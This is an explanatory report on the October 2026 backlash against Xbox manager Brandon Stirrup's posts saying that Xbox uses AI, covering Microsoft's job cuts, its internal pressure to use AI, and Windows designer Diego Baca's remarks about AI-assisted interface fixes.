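# The Xbox strategist who said "We're using AI", and the backlash

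## Xbox, Microsoft and AI before October 2026

Xbox is the video-game business of Microsoft, the American software company. It sells consoles, runs the subscription service Game Pass and owns many game studios. In October 2026 Brandon Stirrup, a manager at Xbox, wrote on the social network X that Xbox uses AI, which prompted a backlash. Xbox's chief executive had made players a promise about AI eight months earlier, and Xbox had since cut many jobs. Without that background, the anger might seem odd to people outside the games industry, since Microsoft sells AI and urges its own employees to use it.

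### The business and who runs it

Microsoft released the first Xbox console in 2001, and much of the business's present size comes from buying other companies. It bought Mojang, the studio behind the building game *Minecraft*, in 2014. It completed its purchases of Bethesda in 2021 and Activision Blizzard in 2023 (Zwiezen, 2026, *The State Of Xbox's 25+ Game Studios*). Bethesda brought *The Elder Scrolls* and *Fallout*. The Activision Blizzard deal, which Fortune (2026) put at $75 billion, brought *Call of Duty*, *World of Warcraft*, *Diablo* and King, the maker of the phone game *Candy Crush*.

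Xbox is a $21 billion business, according to Herrera (2026) in *The non-gamer CEO racing to save Microsoft’s Xbox*. But Joost van Dreunen, who teaches at New York University's business school, told Herrera that a consumer games business is an "odd condiment" for a company that mainly sells software to other companies. Some industry observers wonder whether Microsoft means to sell Xbox or spin it off.

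On 20 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Asha Sharma would run its games business, reporting to chief executive Satya Nadella. She replaced Phil Spencer, who had led gaming for 12 years. Sharma had been an executive at Meta and at the grocery-delivery company Instacart before spending two years at Microsoft, and she had never worked in games. Matt Booty, who had worked in games, became chief content officer under her. The division had nearly 40 studios, according to Nadella. It was then called Microsoft Gaming and took the name Xbox in April.

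In July Sharma announced that Xbox would cut 3,200 jobs over the following year, half of them immediately, and that four studios would leave, with a fifth, Arkane in France, under review. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2026), she told staff, "Our business today is not healthy," and put Xbox's profit margins at between a third and a tenth of those of comparable businesses. Naavik, a games-industry analysis site, noted that Mojang and King had moved out of Booty's content organisation and begun reporting directly to Sharma.

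In a second round on 22 September, Xbox cut another 268 jobs and moved Rare, one of its oldest studios, to Activision, where a new team would also make the next *Halo*, the shooting game most closely associated with the console. Obsidian Entertainment went to Bethesda. Ninja Theory, which Xbox had hoped to sell, faced closure after two agreements fell through, according to Gematsu's *Xbox lays off 268 employees* (2026). By October, "Xbox" meant a head office and platform business plus several large publishing groups. Microsoft had bought most of these groups, so they probably didn't all work in the same way.

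Stirrup was a senior business strategy manager, according to The News International's *Microsoft employee reveals 'truth' about AI at Xbox amid gaming industry backlash* (2026). People with that sort of title usually study markets, costs and competitors, and prepare plans for executives to decide on. They do not normally write a game's code, draw its characters, choose a studio's tools or speak for the company. Stirrup did not head strategy at Xbox either. The Executive Brief's *Asha Sharma’s Xbox “reset” pairs July layoffs with marketing cuts* names Matthew Ball as chief strategy officer. Stirrup was probably better placed to see how the people around him worked than what an animator at Blizzard or a programmer at Bethesda did all day.

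### Generative AI, coding agents and vibe coding

"AI" in these arguments nearly always means generative AI, software that produces text, code, images, sound or video from a written request. An artist planning a level might type "a flooded cathedral at dusk" and get a dozen pictures within minutes. The artist can then use one as a rough guide and paint the final art by hand, or put the generated picture straight into the game. Both count as using generative AI, but players see the generated picture only in the second case.

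A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human help. Suppose a game crashes whenever a second player joins. An ordinary chatbot can suggest a fix based on the error message, but the programmer has to try it. An agent searches the game's files, changes the code that looks faulty, starts the game, reads any new error and repeats the process until the crash is gone or it has no more fixes to try.

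By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They can work in large teams, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Games are slightly harder for them because so much of the work is a matter of taste. An agent can check for itself whether it has fixed a crash, but it has no equally clear way to check whether a jump feels right or a boss fight is worth the trouble.

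Vibe coding means making software by describing the desired result to an AI and accepting its code largely unread. For example, someone who cannot program might ask for a game in which a frog crosses a river, play it, and then ask for a fix because the frog jumps too high. The game may work by evening, but nobody knows what is in the code. This hardly matters for a weekend project, but it matters a good deal for a game that has to run on several machines and take updates for years. A professional who reviews each change an AI agent makes is not vibe coding, even if the software is the same.

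The last term, "AI slop", is an insult for AI output that someone finds low-quality, careless or unwanted, such as a shop page full of near-identical games with generated covers. No technical threshold determines what counts as slop. Some people use the term only for bad work and others for anything AI-generated, so two people can agree that a company should avoid slop and mean different things.

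### What Sharma promised

Sharma's appointment worried people because she came from CoreAI, one of Microsoft's AI groups, and was new to games. Fortune quoted a commenter on X who expected Microsoft to "shove AI into everything at Xbox". On her first day, in a memo to staff that Microsoft (2026) published with the announcement of her appointment, Sharma committed to great games, a return to Xbox's core players, and what she called the future of play. Under the last of these, she wrote that as AI and ways of charging for games evolve, Xbox would not go after quick savings or "flood our ecosystem with soulless AI slop". She also called games an art that humans would always craft, with "the most innovative technology provided by us".

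Taken literally, this is a fairly narrow promise. Sharma said that Xbox would not flood its ecosystem with AI work of a certain kind, which is a commitment about the volume and quality of what reaches players rather than a promise to avoid AI. A programmer could still use an agent to find a bug, and a strategist could use a chatbot to summarise a spreadsheet. The line about innovative technology leaves even more room for AI, since AI is the technology Microsoft promotes most heavily.

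Players could also reasonably have taken the memo to mean something stronger, that Xbox games would be free of AI, because its line about humans crafting games came one sentence after a reference to soulless slop. PCGamesN's *New Xbox boss Asha Sharma promises not to flood its games* presented the memo as an attempt to calm fears of more generative AI in Xbox's games. Sharma's later remarks left room for both readings. She told Variety that she had no tolerance for "bad AI", according to Insider Gaming's *New Microsoft Gaming CEO Has No Tolerance For ‘Bad AI’*. The phrase implies that some AI is good but doesn't specify which. In June, according to Herrera (2026), in *‘Not an Allbirds Moment’*, she described her strategy as one that grounds the console in its gaming roots rather than in AI. That statement was about the direction of the business, not the tools its employees used.

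### Microsoft's pressure on staff to use AI

Elsewhere in Microsoft, leaders had been much blunter about AI. In June 2025, Business Insider obtained an email to managers from Julia Liuson, president of the division that makes Microsoft's tools for programmers. "Using AI is no longer optional," she wrote, calling it core to every role and level (HR Grapevine, 2025). She grouped it with collaboration and effective communication.

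Davis (2025) reported in *‘No Longer Optional’* that Liuson told managers to consider employees' use of internal AI tools when reviewing their performance. Microsoft was also considering a formal measure of AI use for the following year's reviews. HR Grapevine, again drawing on Business Insider, attributed the push to slow adoption of AI inside the company, including Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant.

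It is less certain how far this reached into Xbox. Liuson ran the developer division, and her email to managers does not prove that a studio head at Bethesda had to count anyone's use of Copilot. UNLEASH's *‘AI is no longer optional’ at Microsoft* (2025) did treat the email as a company-wide mandate, and the phrase about every role and level does sound like one. The email is better evidence of the climate at Microsoft, where an ambitious office employee would have had good reason to use AI and to be seen using it.

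Microsoft also advertised its staff's use of AI. Its page *Elevating internal communications at Microsoft with AI* describes how the people who write its staff announcements use AI daily, and quotes one of their managers calling the team "fully dedicated" to AI as a partner in creating content. Microsoft has a commercial interest in showing that its own staff find its AI products useful. In April 2026 just over 3% of the 450 million customers of Microsoft 365, its package of office software, were using the AI assistant that goes with it, according to a Reuters report carried by Allwork.Space. That is about 14 million customers, a disappointing share for a company spending so heavily on AI.

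A Microsoft communications manager could use the company's website to promote AI for creative work, but an Xbox employee who said much the same thing was talking to a different audience, which the head of Xbox had just spent months reassuring.

### Job cuts and buyouts

Microsoft was spending heavily on AI while cutting jobs. It spent $41 billion on capital projects in the quarter that ended in June 2026. *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (Herrera, 2026) describes the company cutting staff to reduce costs while it builds data centres. Microsoft cut more than 15,000 jobs in 2025 and about 4,800 in July 2026, with Xbox taking most of the recent cuts. *Microsoft overhauls Xbox amid broader cuts* (Axios, 2026) describes pressure on Xbox to become more profitable as Microsoft shifts towards AI spending.

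On 23 April 2026, Microsoft also offered voluntary retirement buyouts to about 7% of its American workforce, some 8,750 people according to the calculation in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026). Employees qualified if their age and years of service added up to at least 70. Roughly 30% of those eligible accepted.

Microsoft made a far wider buyout offer on 26 October, about a week after Stirrup's posts. It went to some 60,000 people in the United States, Canada, India and Britain, or 27% of all employees, including vice-presidents. Americans who accept will leave on 31 December with at least eight weeks' pay, health care and continued vesting of their shares. Microsoft did not list the teams included, but *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026) reports that a source told Reuters Xbox was among them. So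 were finance, human resources and Copilot.

Microsoft told John that it expected fewer than 5% of the 60,000 to accept. That would mean under 3,000 departures, close to the roughly 2,600 people who took the much smaller spring offer. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, pointed out to John that Microsoft had grown from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to about 228,000 in 2024 and had shrunk only slightly since, because it was hiring while it laid people off.

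Herrera links AI to the job losses at Xbox through the budget, because data centres cost a great deal and a division with thin margins is an obvious place to save. None of this shows that AI was doing the work of the people who left, though that distinction may matter little to someone who has just lost a job. Among the many online jokes about Sharma, Herrera found a deepfake, a fabricated but realistic video, in which Sharma yells "You're all fired!" at a room of studio staff.

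### Why the subject was sensitive at Xbox

Many people who make games were already unhappy about AI. In a 2026 industry survey, 36% of respondents used generative AI at work and 52% thought it was having a negative effect on the industry, according to EconoTimes' *Xbox Manager Says Hundreds of Employees Use AI Amid Developer Concern* (2026). Some respondents may have used the tools while disliking their effect. An Xbox employee who praised AI in public would probably irritate a fair number of colleagues, as well as the players who object to AI in games.

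The statement that "Xbox uses AI" was also risky because it is so vague. It is true whether one analyst drafts emails with Copilot or a studio fills a game with generated characters. Sharma's promise is compatible with the first use but perhaps not the second. Players cannot see how a studio uses AI, and those who already suspected that Microsoft had sent an AI executive to put AI into their games had little reason to assume the more innocent use.

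An official spokesperson would have known to specify which uses of AI they meant, and would probably have had a lawyer check the wording. The strategy manager posted from a personal account, without that help or the authority to say what the studios did, but his post still made the news because of who employed him.

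## What Brandon Stirrup posted, and what followed

On the weekend of 17 and 18 October 2026, Stirrup made a small video game with a coding agent and wrote about it on X. By Sunday evening he was posting about Xbox. He said that it used AI, as every company did, and that he might lose his job for saying so. He deleted his account on Monday evening.

### The weekend game

Stirrup had never tried to make a game before. He wrote that he had "vibe coded a bad but improvable game in two days" and had spent only three hours of that time actively working on it, according to GamesRadar+'s *Xbox business manager says devs not using AI shouldn't*. GamesRadar+ put the two days in its headline, while Hindustan Times' *Xbox exec Brandon Stirrup admits widespread AI use in gaming industry* (2026) gave the time as three hours.

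The agent seems to have done much of the work while he was out. In a later post, reproduced in *Xbox Business Manager* (Co, 2026), Stirrup said he had also been to an American football game, taken his daughter to the park and spent time with family that weekend. He attached a video of the agent repeatedly testing and changing the game. He explained that the picture kept freezing because the agent was taking screenshots to see the results of its work.

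Co also reports that Stirrup used "Unreal with MCP". Unreal is a professional game engine, the software that handles a game's graphics, physics and sound. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way to let an AI model operate other programs, in this case the engine. Stirrup later wrote that anyone could make a game with "a simple prompt", but his own took three hours of his time and probably far more of the agent's, and it relied on an engine that other people had spent decades building.

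He concluded from the experience that anyone could now build a game, and wrote that a five- or ten-year plan without AI was a plan for "a fake future". He wondered what he could do with two people helping him for a year. He also claimed that work that used to take a porting team months now takes a weekend, according to *Menedżer Xboxa wychwalał AI i rozwścieczył graczy. Po fali krytyki zniknął* (Berlik, 2026). Porting means rebuilding an existing game to run on a different machine or in a browser.

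### Sunday evening

The posts that made the news came after that. X gives each post a number that encodes when it was sent, so the posts reproduced by Co and by Gilbert (2026) in *Microsoft Employee Shares Their 'Truth' About AI Usage At Xbox & Beyond* can be put in order to the minute.

| US Eastern time, Sunday 18 October | What Stirrup posted |
|---|---|
| 7:17 pm | He is "happy to take the hit" if "hundreds at Xbox can stop pretending that they’re not using AI" |
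| 8:08 pm | "Gaming is the only industry slow-walking the transition because users have negative sentiment" |
| 8:54 pm | Leaders in gaming, and only in gaming, are afraid to talk about AI. "Users want the truth. We’re using AI." |
| 9:24 pm | He loves Xbox and Microsoft, expects some people to "persecute" him, and wants the company to get this over with and move on |
| 11:48 pm | The video of the agent at work on his game |

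Some reports date most of these posts to Monday 19 October, probably because it was already Monday in Europe and in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Grayson (2026), in *Dear Tim Sweeney, You Could Learn A Thing Or Two*, for example, describes Stirrup as still posting "going into Monday". A Bluesky user had shared the news by 10:43 pm Eastern on Sunday, which fits the earlier date.

Press reports give no exact time for two of his best-known posts. In one, he said that if he lost his job the next day it would be because "I told you the truth that nobody wants you to know". In the other, he told any game developer "refusing to believe that AI has a place in your future" that they "should not be in the business of being a business". He kept posting for at least four and a half hours and had time to reconsider, so this is unlikely to have been a slip.

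### Monday, and the deleted account

Hales (2026) published *We're using AI* at 7:05 am Eastern on Monday, and Co and Gilbert followed within about two hours. Grayson writes that Stirrup deleted his account that evening. According to PC Gamer's *Xbox biz guy deletes his X account*, the deletion came less than 24 hours after his remark about developers who reject AI.

Reports differ on what Stirrup deleted. According to the summary of Bea (2026), in *Xbox manager says AI is already being used in game development*, he deleted his "comments". But in the article itself, which Slashdot's *Xbox Manager* (2026) excerpts at length, Bea writes that he deactivated his account, and nearly every other report agrees that he removed the whole account. X normally keeps a deactivated account for 30 days before erasing it, so "deactivated" and "deleted" probably describe the same act. Berlik writes that Stirrup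 removed his social media "profiles", but he seems to have kept at least one, because Parrish (2026), in *Xbox Manager Tries To Legitimize AI In Wild Rant*, still linked to his LinkedIn page the next day.

An Xbox source told PC Gamer that he left because of "the volume of replies he was receiving", according to Grayson. That is plausible, but it comes from one unnamed person and doesn't rule out that someone at Microsoft had spoken to him first. The deletion did little to hide the posts, because people had already taken screenshots, which spread on X, Bluesky and Reddit.

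Microsoft does not appear to have commented publicly on the posts. In early December 2026, it was still not publicly known whether Stirrup had kept his job. Müller wrote in *„Vielleicht werde ich gefeuert“* on 20 October that this was unclear, and Berlik found no sign that Microsoft had disciplined Stirrup. Bea and Slashdot still described him as an Xbox manager around the end of October, but they may have been repeating the title from earlier reports. If he has left, the reason may be hard to establish, because Microsoft's October buyout offer reportedly included Xbox.

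### What people objected to

Grayson and Parrish both complained that Stirrup had revealed nothing new. Grayson called it "extremely well known" that some developers at Microsoft's studios use AI. Parrish pointed to Xbox Labs, a programme for experimental game ideas that Xbox had announced days earlier, as a sign that the company was already trying to take control of AI-made games. Their objection is a good answer to Stirrup's claim to be telling a truth that nobody wanted people to know, but a weaker one to his complaint that leaders in gaming are afraid to discuss AI, since a company can avoid talking about something everyone already knows. Parrish accepted that complaint, writing "That one's true".

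Parrish also thought Stirrup had dismissed his own customers. Stirrup said players' dislike of AI was holding the industry back, and contrasted it with "reality". Parrish replied that Xbox, as a business, needs people who want to buy what it sells, and that these people hate AI. For a company selling entertainment, that dislike is surely part of the reality. Parrish compared the posts to the earlier promotion of the metaverse and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership), when companies also told consumers to get on board or be left behind.

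The remark about developers probably did him the most damage. PC Gamer and GamesRadar+ both put it in their headlines, and Co wrote that he had "blasted his own peers". About half the respondents in a 2026 industry survey thought generative AI was harming the industry, so he was telling many working developers, presumably including some at Xbox's own studios, that they were in the wrong trade. The July layoffs at Xbox were also still recent.

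GamesRadar+ stressed that Stirrup had never made a game before that weekend but was convinced that vibe coding was the way forward for the industry. His inexperience is a fair reason to doubt what he said about making games, but it matters much less to his claim that people at Xbox use AI, which any observant employee could make. Parrish noticed that Stirrup's LinkedIn page repeatedly mentions AI as part of his daily work, so he could at least speak about his own use of it.

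Bea objected to the claim that "everyone" uses generative AI, calling it "clearly false". Bea was not surprised that Xbox might use AI as much as Stirrup implied, and listed Capcom, Square Enix, Sega, Nexon and Activision among the companies that have used AI in their games or pledged to. But Bea also named smaller companies that oppose generative AI, including Finji, which published the adventure game *Tunic*, and ConcernedApe, which made the farming game *Stardew Valley*.

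Stirrup had few defenders in the press. Gilbert was the mildest, summarising his case without mockery and hoping that Microsoft would not fire him. Co said that AI in game development "is happening whether we like it or not", and Müller called him unusually open, but none of the three defended what he had said about developers.

The public's opinion is harder to judge, because journalists described the replies as hostile and numerous but quoted few of them and gave no count. Even a large count would not show whether people were objecting to generated art in games or to being told to find another career.

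### The argument in his posts

Stirrup scattered his argument over several posts. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Xbox uses AI.
2. So does every other company.
3. Only games companies pretend otherwise, and they do so because players dislike AI.
4. A prompt can already make a game.
5. Users want the truth.

He concluded from them that Xbox should say openly that it uses AI and that developers who refuse AI should not be in business.

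The case for openness depends on whether Xbox uses AI and pretends not to, and whether users want the truth. Xbox could owe players an honest account of its AI use even if a prompt couldn't make a game, or if AI were no help at all in making games. The case also holds if some other companies don't use AI. If anything, openness is more useful then, because players who want to avoid AI can buy from those companies.

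Stirrup also wanted openness for the sake of employees, so that "hundreds at Xbox" could stop pretending. If they do feel they have to hide how they work, that is a problem for them whether or not players care. But he gave no examples, and the claim is odd given that a senior Microsoft executive had told managers the year before that using AI was no longer optional. Perhaps people at Xbox used AI freely at work and kept quiet about it in public, which would explain the discrepancy but make "pretending" a rather strong word.

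Stirrup's conclusion about developers depends on the claims that every company uses AI and that a prompt can already make a game. It also assumes, though he didn't say so, that studios using AI will work so much faster or more cheaply that the others cannot survive. One bad game made in a weekend is weak evidence for that. And if anyone can now build a game, as he said, building one with AI gives a studio no particular advantage. A studio would still need good ideas, taste or a loyal audience, and developers who refuse AI may have those.

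The players' dislike of AI, which Stirrup used to explain why games companies keep quiet, also counts against this second conclusion. If many players dislike AI, a studio that refuses to use it can appeal to them, and *Stardew Valley* shows that a studio opposed to generative AI can have a very successful game.

Stirrup's wording was narrower than most of the headlines. He was addressing developers who refuse to believe that AI has a place in their future, a smaller group than those who don't use it now. His description excludes someone who paints every character by hand but expects to use an agent to find bugs. It is unclear whether "should not be in the business" meant that developers who reject AI will fail or that they ought to leave. Berlik reports him as saying that developers who oppose AI do not understand the realities of business, which suggests he mainly meant that they will fail,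 though the remark still read as an insult.

"Negative sentiment" and "users want the truth" are compatible, since people often want to know about something because they dislike it. Some players feel this way about AI. Bea mentions a popular browser extension that makes AI disclosures easier to see on Steam, the online shop for PC games. In these disclosures, developers state publicly that a game was made with generative AI or contains its output. People who install the extension presumably want the truth, and many of them probably want it so that they can buy something else.

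This weakens Stirrup's hope that honesty would let everyone "accept and move forward". He seems to have assumed that players would get used to Xbox using AI once it admitted doing so, and some might. Bea notes that many players and developers accept AI for writing code but oppose it elsewhere, so a player might not mind learning that an agent had fixed some bugs in a favourite game. But "We're using AI" was too vague for players to know whether Xbox was using it that way.

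### Admission, advocacy or whistleblowing

Stirrup could make an admission about his own work, but he had no evident authority to make one for Xbox, so "We're using AI" is better understood as an employee's testimony. It is good evidence that people around him used AI. The figure of "hundreds" is weaker, because he did not explain how he arrived at it and named no studio, tool or task.

Stirrup's statement was also compatible with Xbox's official position that Microsoft had issued no directive on AI, since hundreds of employees could use AI without one. Matt Booty, the chief content officer, had stated that position in February, according to Insider Gaming's *Xbox CCO Says There’s No AI Directive From Microsoft Higher-Ups*.

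Whistleblowing means exposing wrongdoing, usually something illegal or dangerous, often to a regulator or someone else who can stop it. Using AI to write code or prepare a business plan is legal, and Microsoft encourages it, although Stirrup's post about the truth that nobody wants people to know sounds like whistleblowing. The word "pretending" comes closer to an accusation, but he identified no false statement by anyone. He might have had a case if he had shown that Xbox had lied about its AI use to investors, or to a shop that requires disclosure. He also approved of the AI use he was exposing, while whistleblowers usually object to what they expose.

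In his posts, he mostly argued that Xbox should talk about AI, other companies should adopt it faster and developers should accept it. His admission that Xbox was using AI let him present his opinion about where the industry should go as a fact that others were hiding. This may be one reason the reaction was so hostile. People would probably have been bored if he had said only that his team used AI for research and planning.

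### "If I'm fired"

Stirrup said that he might lose his job for telling the truth. Microsoft could have had several other reasons to dismiss him. He had appeared to speak for Xbox without permission, and had disparaged developers, some of whom presumably worked for the same company. He had also described customers' opinions as an obstacle, in a year when Xbox's new chief executive was trying to win those customers back. An employer could object to all of this while agreeing that Xbox uses AI.

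People rarely endanger their jobs for something they don't believe, so the remark is some evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about other companies or about what a prompt can do.

He had apparently lost a job at Xbox before. After Microsoft's layoffs of July 2025, Tech4Gamers' *Laid Off Xbox Employee Defends Microsoft; Says Everyone Need To Embrace AI* described a Brandon Stirrup who had been a senior business manager at Xbox Game Studios since 2022 and had spent nearly ten years at Microsoft. He posted that Xbox had laid him off but that he understood the company's investment in AI, and that people who failed to embrace AI would be replaced. The name, career and opinions match, but this is a single report, and it is unclear how or when he returned. If he is the same man, he knew what he was risking, and he still held his views on AI after a layoff that many people blamed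 on AI spending.

American law would probably have given him little protection. Nearly all states follow at-will employment, under which an employer can dismiss someone at any time, for any reason or none, unless the law forbids that reason. The law forbids firing someone because of their race, for example, or in retaliation for reporting certain kinds of fraud, but most states do not forbid firing someone for embarrassing the company with a true statement. The constitutional right to free speech would not have helped him much either, because it restrains the government, not private employers.

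The main exception that might apply is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It protects employees, unionized or not, who act together over pay or working conditions, and it can cover their social media posts. One person's post can qualify if the writer is speaking for colleagues or trying to get them to act together, but not if it is a purely personal complaint. Stirrup said he was taking the hit for hundreds of others, and a lawyer might argue that having to hide how you do your job is a working condition. But he never said any of those colleagues had asked him to speak, and much of his post was about other companies and what developers ought to believe.

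The Act might also not cover him. It excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct other employees using their own judgement. Having "manager" in a job title is not enough to make someone a supervisor, and it is not publicly known whether anyone reported to him. The courts also exclude managerial employees, who use some discretion in helping to make or carry out company policy. A senior strategy manager could plausibly count as one even with no staff.

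### An earlier deleted post at Xbox

Another Xbox employee had drawn criticism over AI 15 months earlier. In July 2025, Microsoft announced layoffs that could affect more than 9,000 people. That week, Matt Turnbull, an executive producer at Xbox Game Studios Publishing, suggested on LinkedIn that those losing their jobs use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot. He said these could reduce the "emotional and cognitive load" of a layoff, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Xbox producer criticised for suggesting laid-off devs should use AI*. He included sample prompts for career planning, networking and "emotional clarity & confidence". One asked the chatbot to help with impostor syndrome after a layoff by reminding the user what they were good at.

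Turnbull was much more careful than Stirrup. He acknowledged that these tools provoke strong feelings and wrote that no AI could replace a person's own voice or experience, but he still drew criticism. Eric Smith, a ZeniMax Online producer affected by the layoffs, told him to "read the room". Paul Murphy, a game designer, wrote that Turnbull should at least assume that people the company had once hired could write their own résumés. By 4 July, two days after Microsoft announced the cuts, Turnbull had taken the post down because of the backlash, according to GamingBolt's *Xbox Producer Suggests Those Hit by Lay-Offs Should Use AI* (2025). A copy survived because Brandon Sheffield, director of the studio Necrosoft Games, had posted it on Bluesky.

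Both men worked on the publishing and business side of Xbox, and both recommended AI in a personal post. After being criticized, Turnbull removed his post and Stirrup removed his whole account, but other people kept copies. Unlike Stirrup, Turnbull had made no claim about how Xbox makes its games. His critics objected mainly to the timing and to who was giving the advice. Press reports had linked the layoffs to the cost of Microsoft's investment in AI, and Turnbull, a manager at Microsoft, was recommending the company's own chatbot to the people it was laying off.

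## The Windows design team's use of AI

Another Microsoft employee drew anger that week for writing about AI on X. Diego Baca, who leads design for Windows 11, conceded that the operating system looks inconsistent and said AI was helping his team fix it. *We expect more from ourselves, too* (Hales, 2026) reported his remarks on Tuesday 20 October, the morning after Stirrup deleted his account.

### Baca's reply to Chris Pirillo

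On or shortly before 20 October, Baca replied to a question from Chris Pirillo, a technology blogger, about the mismatched styles in Windows 11. Baca said that everyone expects the parts of Windows to be consistent, and that work on this was under way and speeding up, according to Sina's *五年了还在修！微软承认Win11界面太乱* (2026). He also wrote that "AI has already helped our design team accelerate significantly" and that "we're even seeing designers contribute directly to code fixes", as quoted in TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features*.

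Sina calls Baca vice president of product design, while TechRadar later called him VP of Design for Windows. These titles probably describe the same job. Baca described himself on a speaker page for a Microsoft design event as a designer from Lima who had worked on Bing and Teams before managing the Windows design team. Marcus Ash has a broader role, leading design and research for both Windows and Microsoft's devices.

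Microsoft had already admitted that Windows looked inconsistent. Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, mentioned "inconsistent dialogs" in November 2025, according to Windows Central's *Windows president addresses current state of Windows 11 after AI backlash*. (A dialog is a small window where the user answers a question or chooses an option.) In March 2026, Microsoft published a plan to improve the performance, reliability and "craft" of Windows 11 within the year.

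The use of AI to write Windows was also public knowledge. In September, Abhijith M B (2026) reported in *Microsoft engineer says "typing code is absolutely over"* that Microsoft was already building Windows 11 in the way the engineer, David Fowler, described. Baca's news was that designers, who have traditionally left the code to engineers, were now changing it themselves.

He did not say how much faster the team had become. Sina noted that he gave no timetable for the AI-assisted work and did not say how much of Windows it would cover. According to WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026), a refreshed interface may arrive with version 27H2, which Microsoft reportedly plans for the second half of 2027.

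### Why old and new parts coexist

Windows 11 came out in 2021, but some of its interface is decades older. Most everyday options are in the modern Settings app. Windows Latest (2026) reported in April that Settings is slowly replacing the Control Panel, but that users may still end up in the Control Panel when they want advanced network options or detailed device management. The two look as though different companies made them. Endicott (2026), in *Windows 11 is getting a 4-pixel upgrade*, compared the result to "several operating systems in a trenchcoat".

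Microsoft cannot simply delete the old parts, because other companies' software depends on them. A hardware maker may have added its own page to the Control Panel, for example, and a business program may need to open a particular part of it. In an interview quoted by OSnews, Ash said that before switching over, Microsoft must make sure a modern replacement does what the old part did.

Some critics think this excuses too much. Windows Central's *Windows 11 is improving fast, but the road here was rough* accepts that businesses need the old parts but argues that Microsoft could have prioritized a unified system from the beginning. OSnews suggests running the old components separately, and only when an old program needs them, so that Microsoft could change the rest of Windows freely, though its writer admits he or she has no expertise in the matter.

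If compatibility is the main obstacle, AI may help less than Baca implied. An agent can quickly redraw an old dialog and search Microsoft's code for anything that uses it, but it cannot search the software that runs a hospital's 15-year-old eye scanner, which may also use that dialog.

### How a designer fixes code

A designer normally draws a picture or clickable mock-up of a screen and hands it to an engineer, who writes the code. If the finished screen is slightly wrong, the designer has to ask the engineer to fix it, and small fixes can wait a long time behind more urgent work. A designer who can edit the code makes the fix directly.

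A design fault can be very small. Endicott wrote about a four-pixel change to the Start menu's search box and took it as a hint of a wider push for consistency. It isn't clear who made the change or how, but it is the kind of detail a designer would notice and an engineer might miss.

With a coding agent, the designer could ask for the search box to line up with the one in another menu. The agent would find the file that sets the box's position, change the number, build a test copy and open it. The designer would look at the result, perhaps ask for another adjustment, and submit the change. This requires a good eye and some knowledge of how Windows should look, but not much knowledge of programming.

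Microsoft has published instructions that help agents do this sort of work. They cover WinUI, Microsoft's current toolkit for building Windows interfaces, and work with agents from several companies, including GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Visual Studio Magazine (2026), they guide an agent through design, building, running, testing and release. Outside developers can use them, but Baca's team may use something different.

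Windows has so many old dialogs that fixing them one at a time would be slow even with an agent. In March, Ash wrote that his team was building tools to modernise them on a larger scale, according to Windows Latest (2026).

### Who checks the changes

Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly who reviews the Windows designers' fixes. At most software companies, a designer or engineer submits a change as a "pull request", and an engineer who knows that part of the program reviews it before it is added to the shared code. Automated tests usually run on it as well.

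A fuller account comes from another Microsoft design team, which works on tools for developers who use Azure, the company's cloud service. *Designing product simplicity for the AI era*, written by the head of that team, describes designers contributing directly to production code, the code that customers run, and mentions colleagues reviewing pull requests. The Windows team probably has a similar review process, since a mistake there could affect far more people.

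The Azure account also gives a reason to doubt that faster work will make Windows more consistent. It reports that the same forces that sped teams up made it harder to keep their products alike. Teams had built websites from the same buttons and tables but given them different menus and page layouts. According to the account, agents can make this worse because they draw on earlier choices that may have been wrong. Windows has several decades of earlier choices, so an agent asked to repair one dialog could easily copy the faults of another.

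Her team's remedy is a shared set of designs and written guidance. Agents can consult the guidance through MCP, the standard that connected Stirrup's agent to a game engine, but this access is still experimental. No Azure site used the shared designs in June 2026, but more than five had installed them by August. Baca's designers would presumably need something similar for AI to make Windows more uniform as well as quicker to change.

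### "Microslop" and Linux

TechRadar reported "angry 'Microslop' outbursts on social media" in response to Baca. People also talked of Windows users moving to Linux, a free operating system, and of this finally making Linux mainstream.

Talk of moving to Linux is a poor guide to what people will do, because switching can mean giving up familiar programs or finding that an old printer no longer works. Compatibility makes Windows look untidy, but it is also one of the main reasons people and businesses stay with it.

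The nickname "Microslop" was about ten months old by then. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had written in a blog post welcoming 2026 that people needed to get beyond arguing about "slop vs. sophistication". People who disliked Microsoft's AI products responded by combining "Microsoft" with "slop", and the name spread widely.

Microsoft then blocked posts containing "Microslop" on its Copilot server on Discord, a chat service, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is trying to forget 'Microslop' now rather than censor the word*. Microsoft called the block a "temporary anti-spam measure". That may be true, since people do flood chat channels with popular insults, but the block also gave them a new reason to repeat this one. By September Microsoft had lifted the block, and a search of the server found more than 200 uses of the word.

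### AI in Windows and AI used to make Windows

People use "Microslop" for two complaints. One is that Microsoft adds AI features to Windows that users did not ask for, such as a Copilot button in a simple text editor. The other is that Microsoft uses AI to build Windows, including parts that contain no AI. Baca was describing how his team builds Windows, but his audience was already annoyed by the AI features.

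Microsoft had been making some concessions on AI features. In November 2025, Davuluri drew heavy criticism for a post about turning Windows into an "agentic OS", an operating system in which AI agents carry out tasks for the user. He later disabled replies to it, according to Windows Central. Windows Latest (2026) reported that by May 2026 Microsoft had scaled back Copilot in Notepad, the Snipping Tool and Photos, though its executives still saw agents as the future of Windows.

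In the same week as Baca's reply, Microsoft was removing more of Copilot. TechRadar reported that it was retiring several items from the right-click menu for files, including ones that summarised or compared files. People who dislike AI in Windows might have welcomed this, but according to TechRadar's headline, Baca's admission overshadowed it.

Removing a menu item does not address objections to AI-written code. Users can ignore a Copilot button or sometimes turn it off, but they cannot tell which lines of Windows an agent wrote, let alone remove them. They have to trust Microsoft to check the agent's code, and many Windows users have lost some of that trust.

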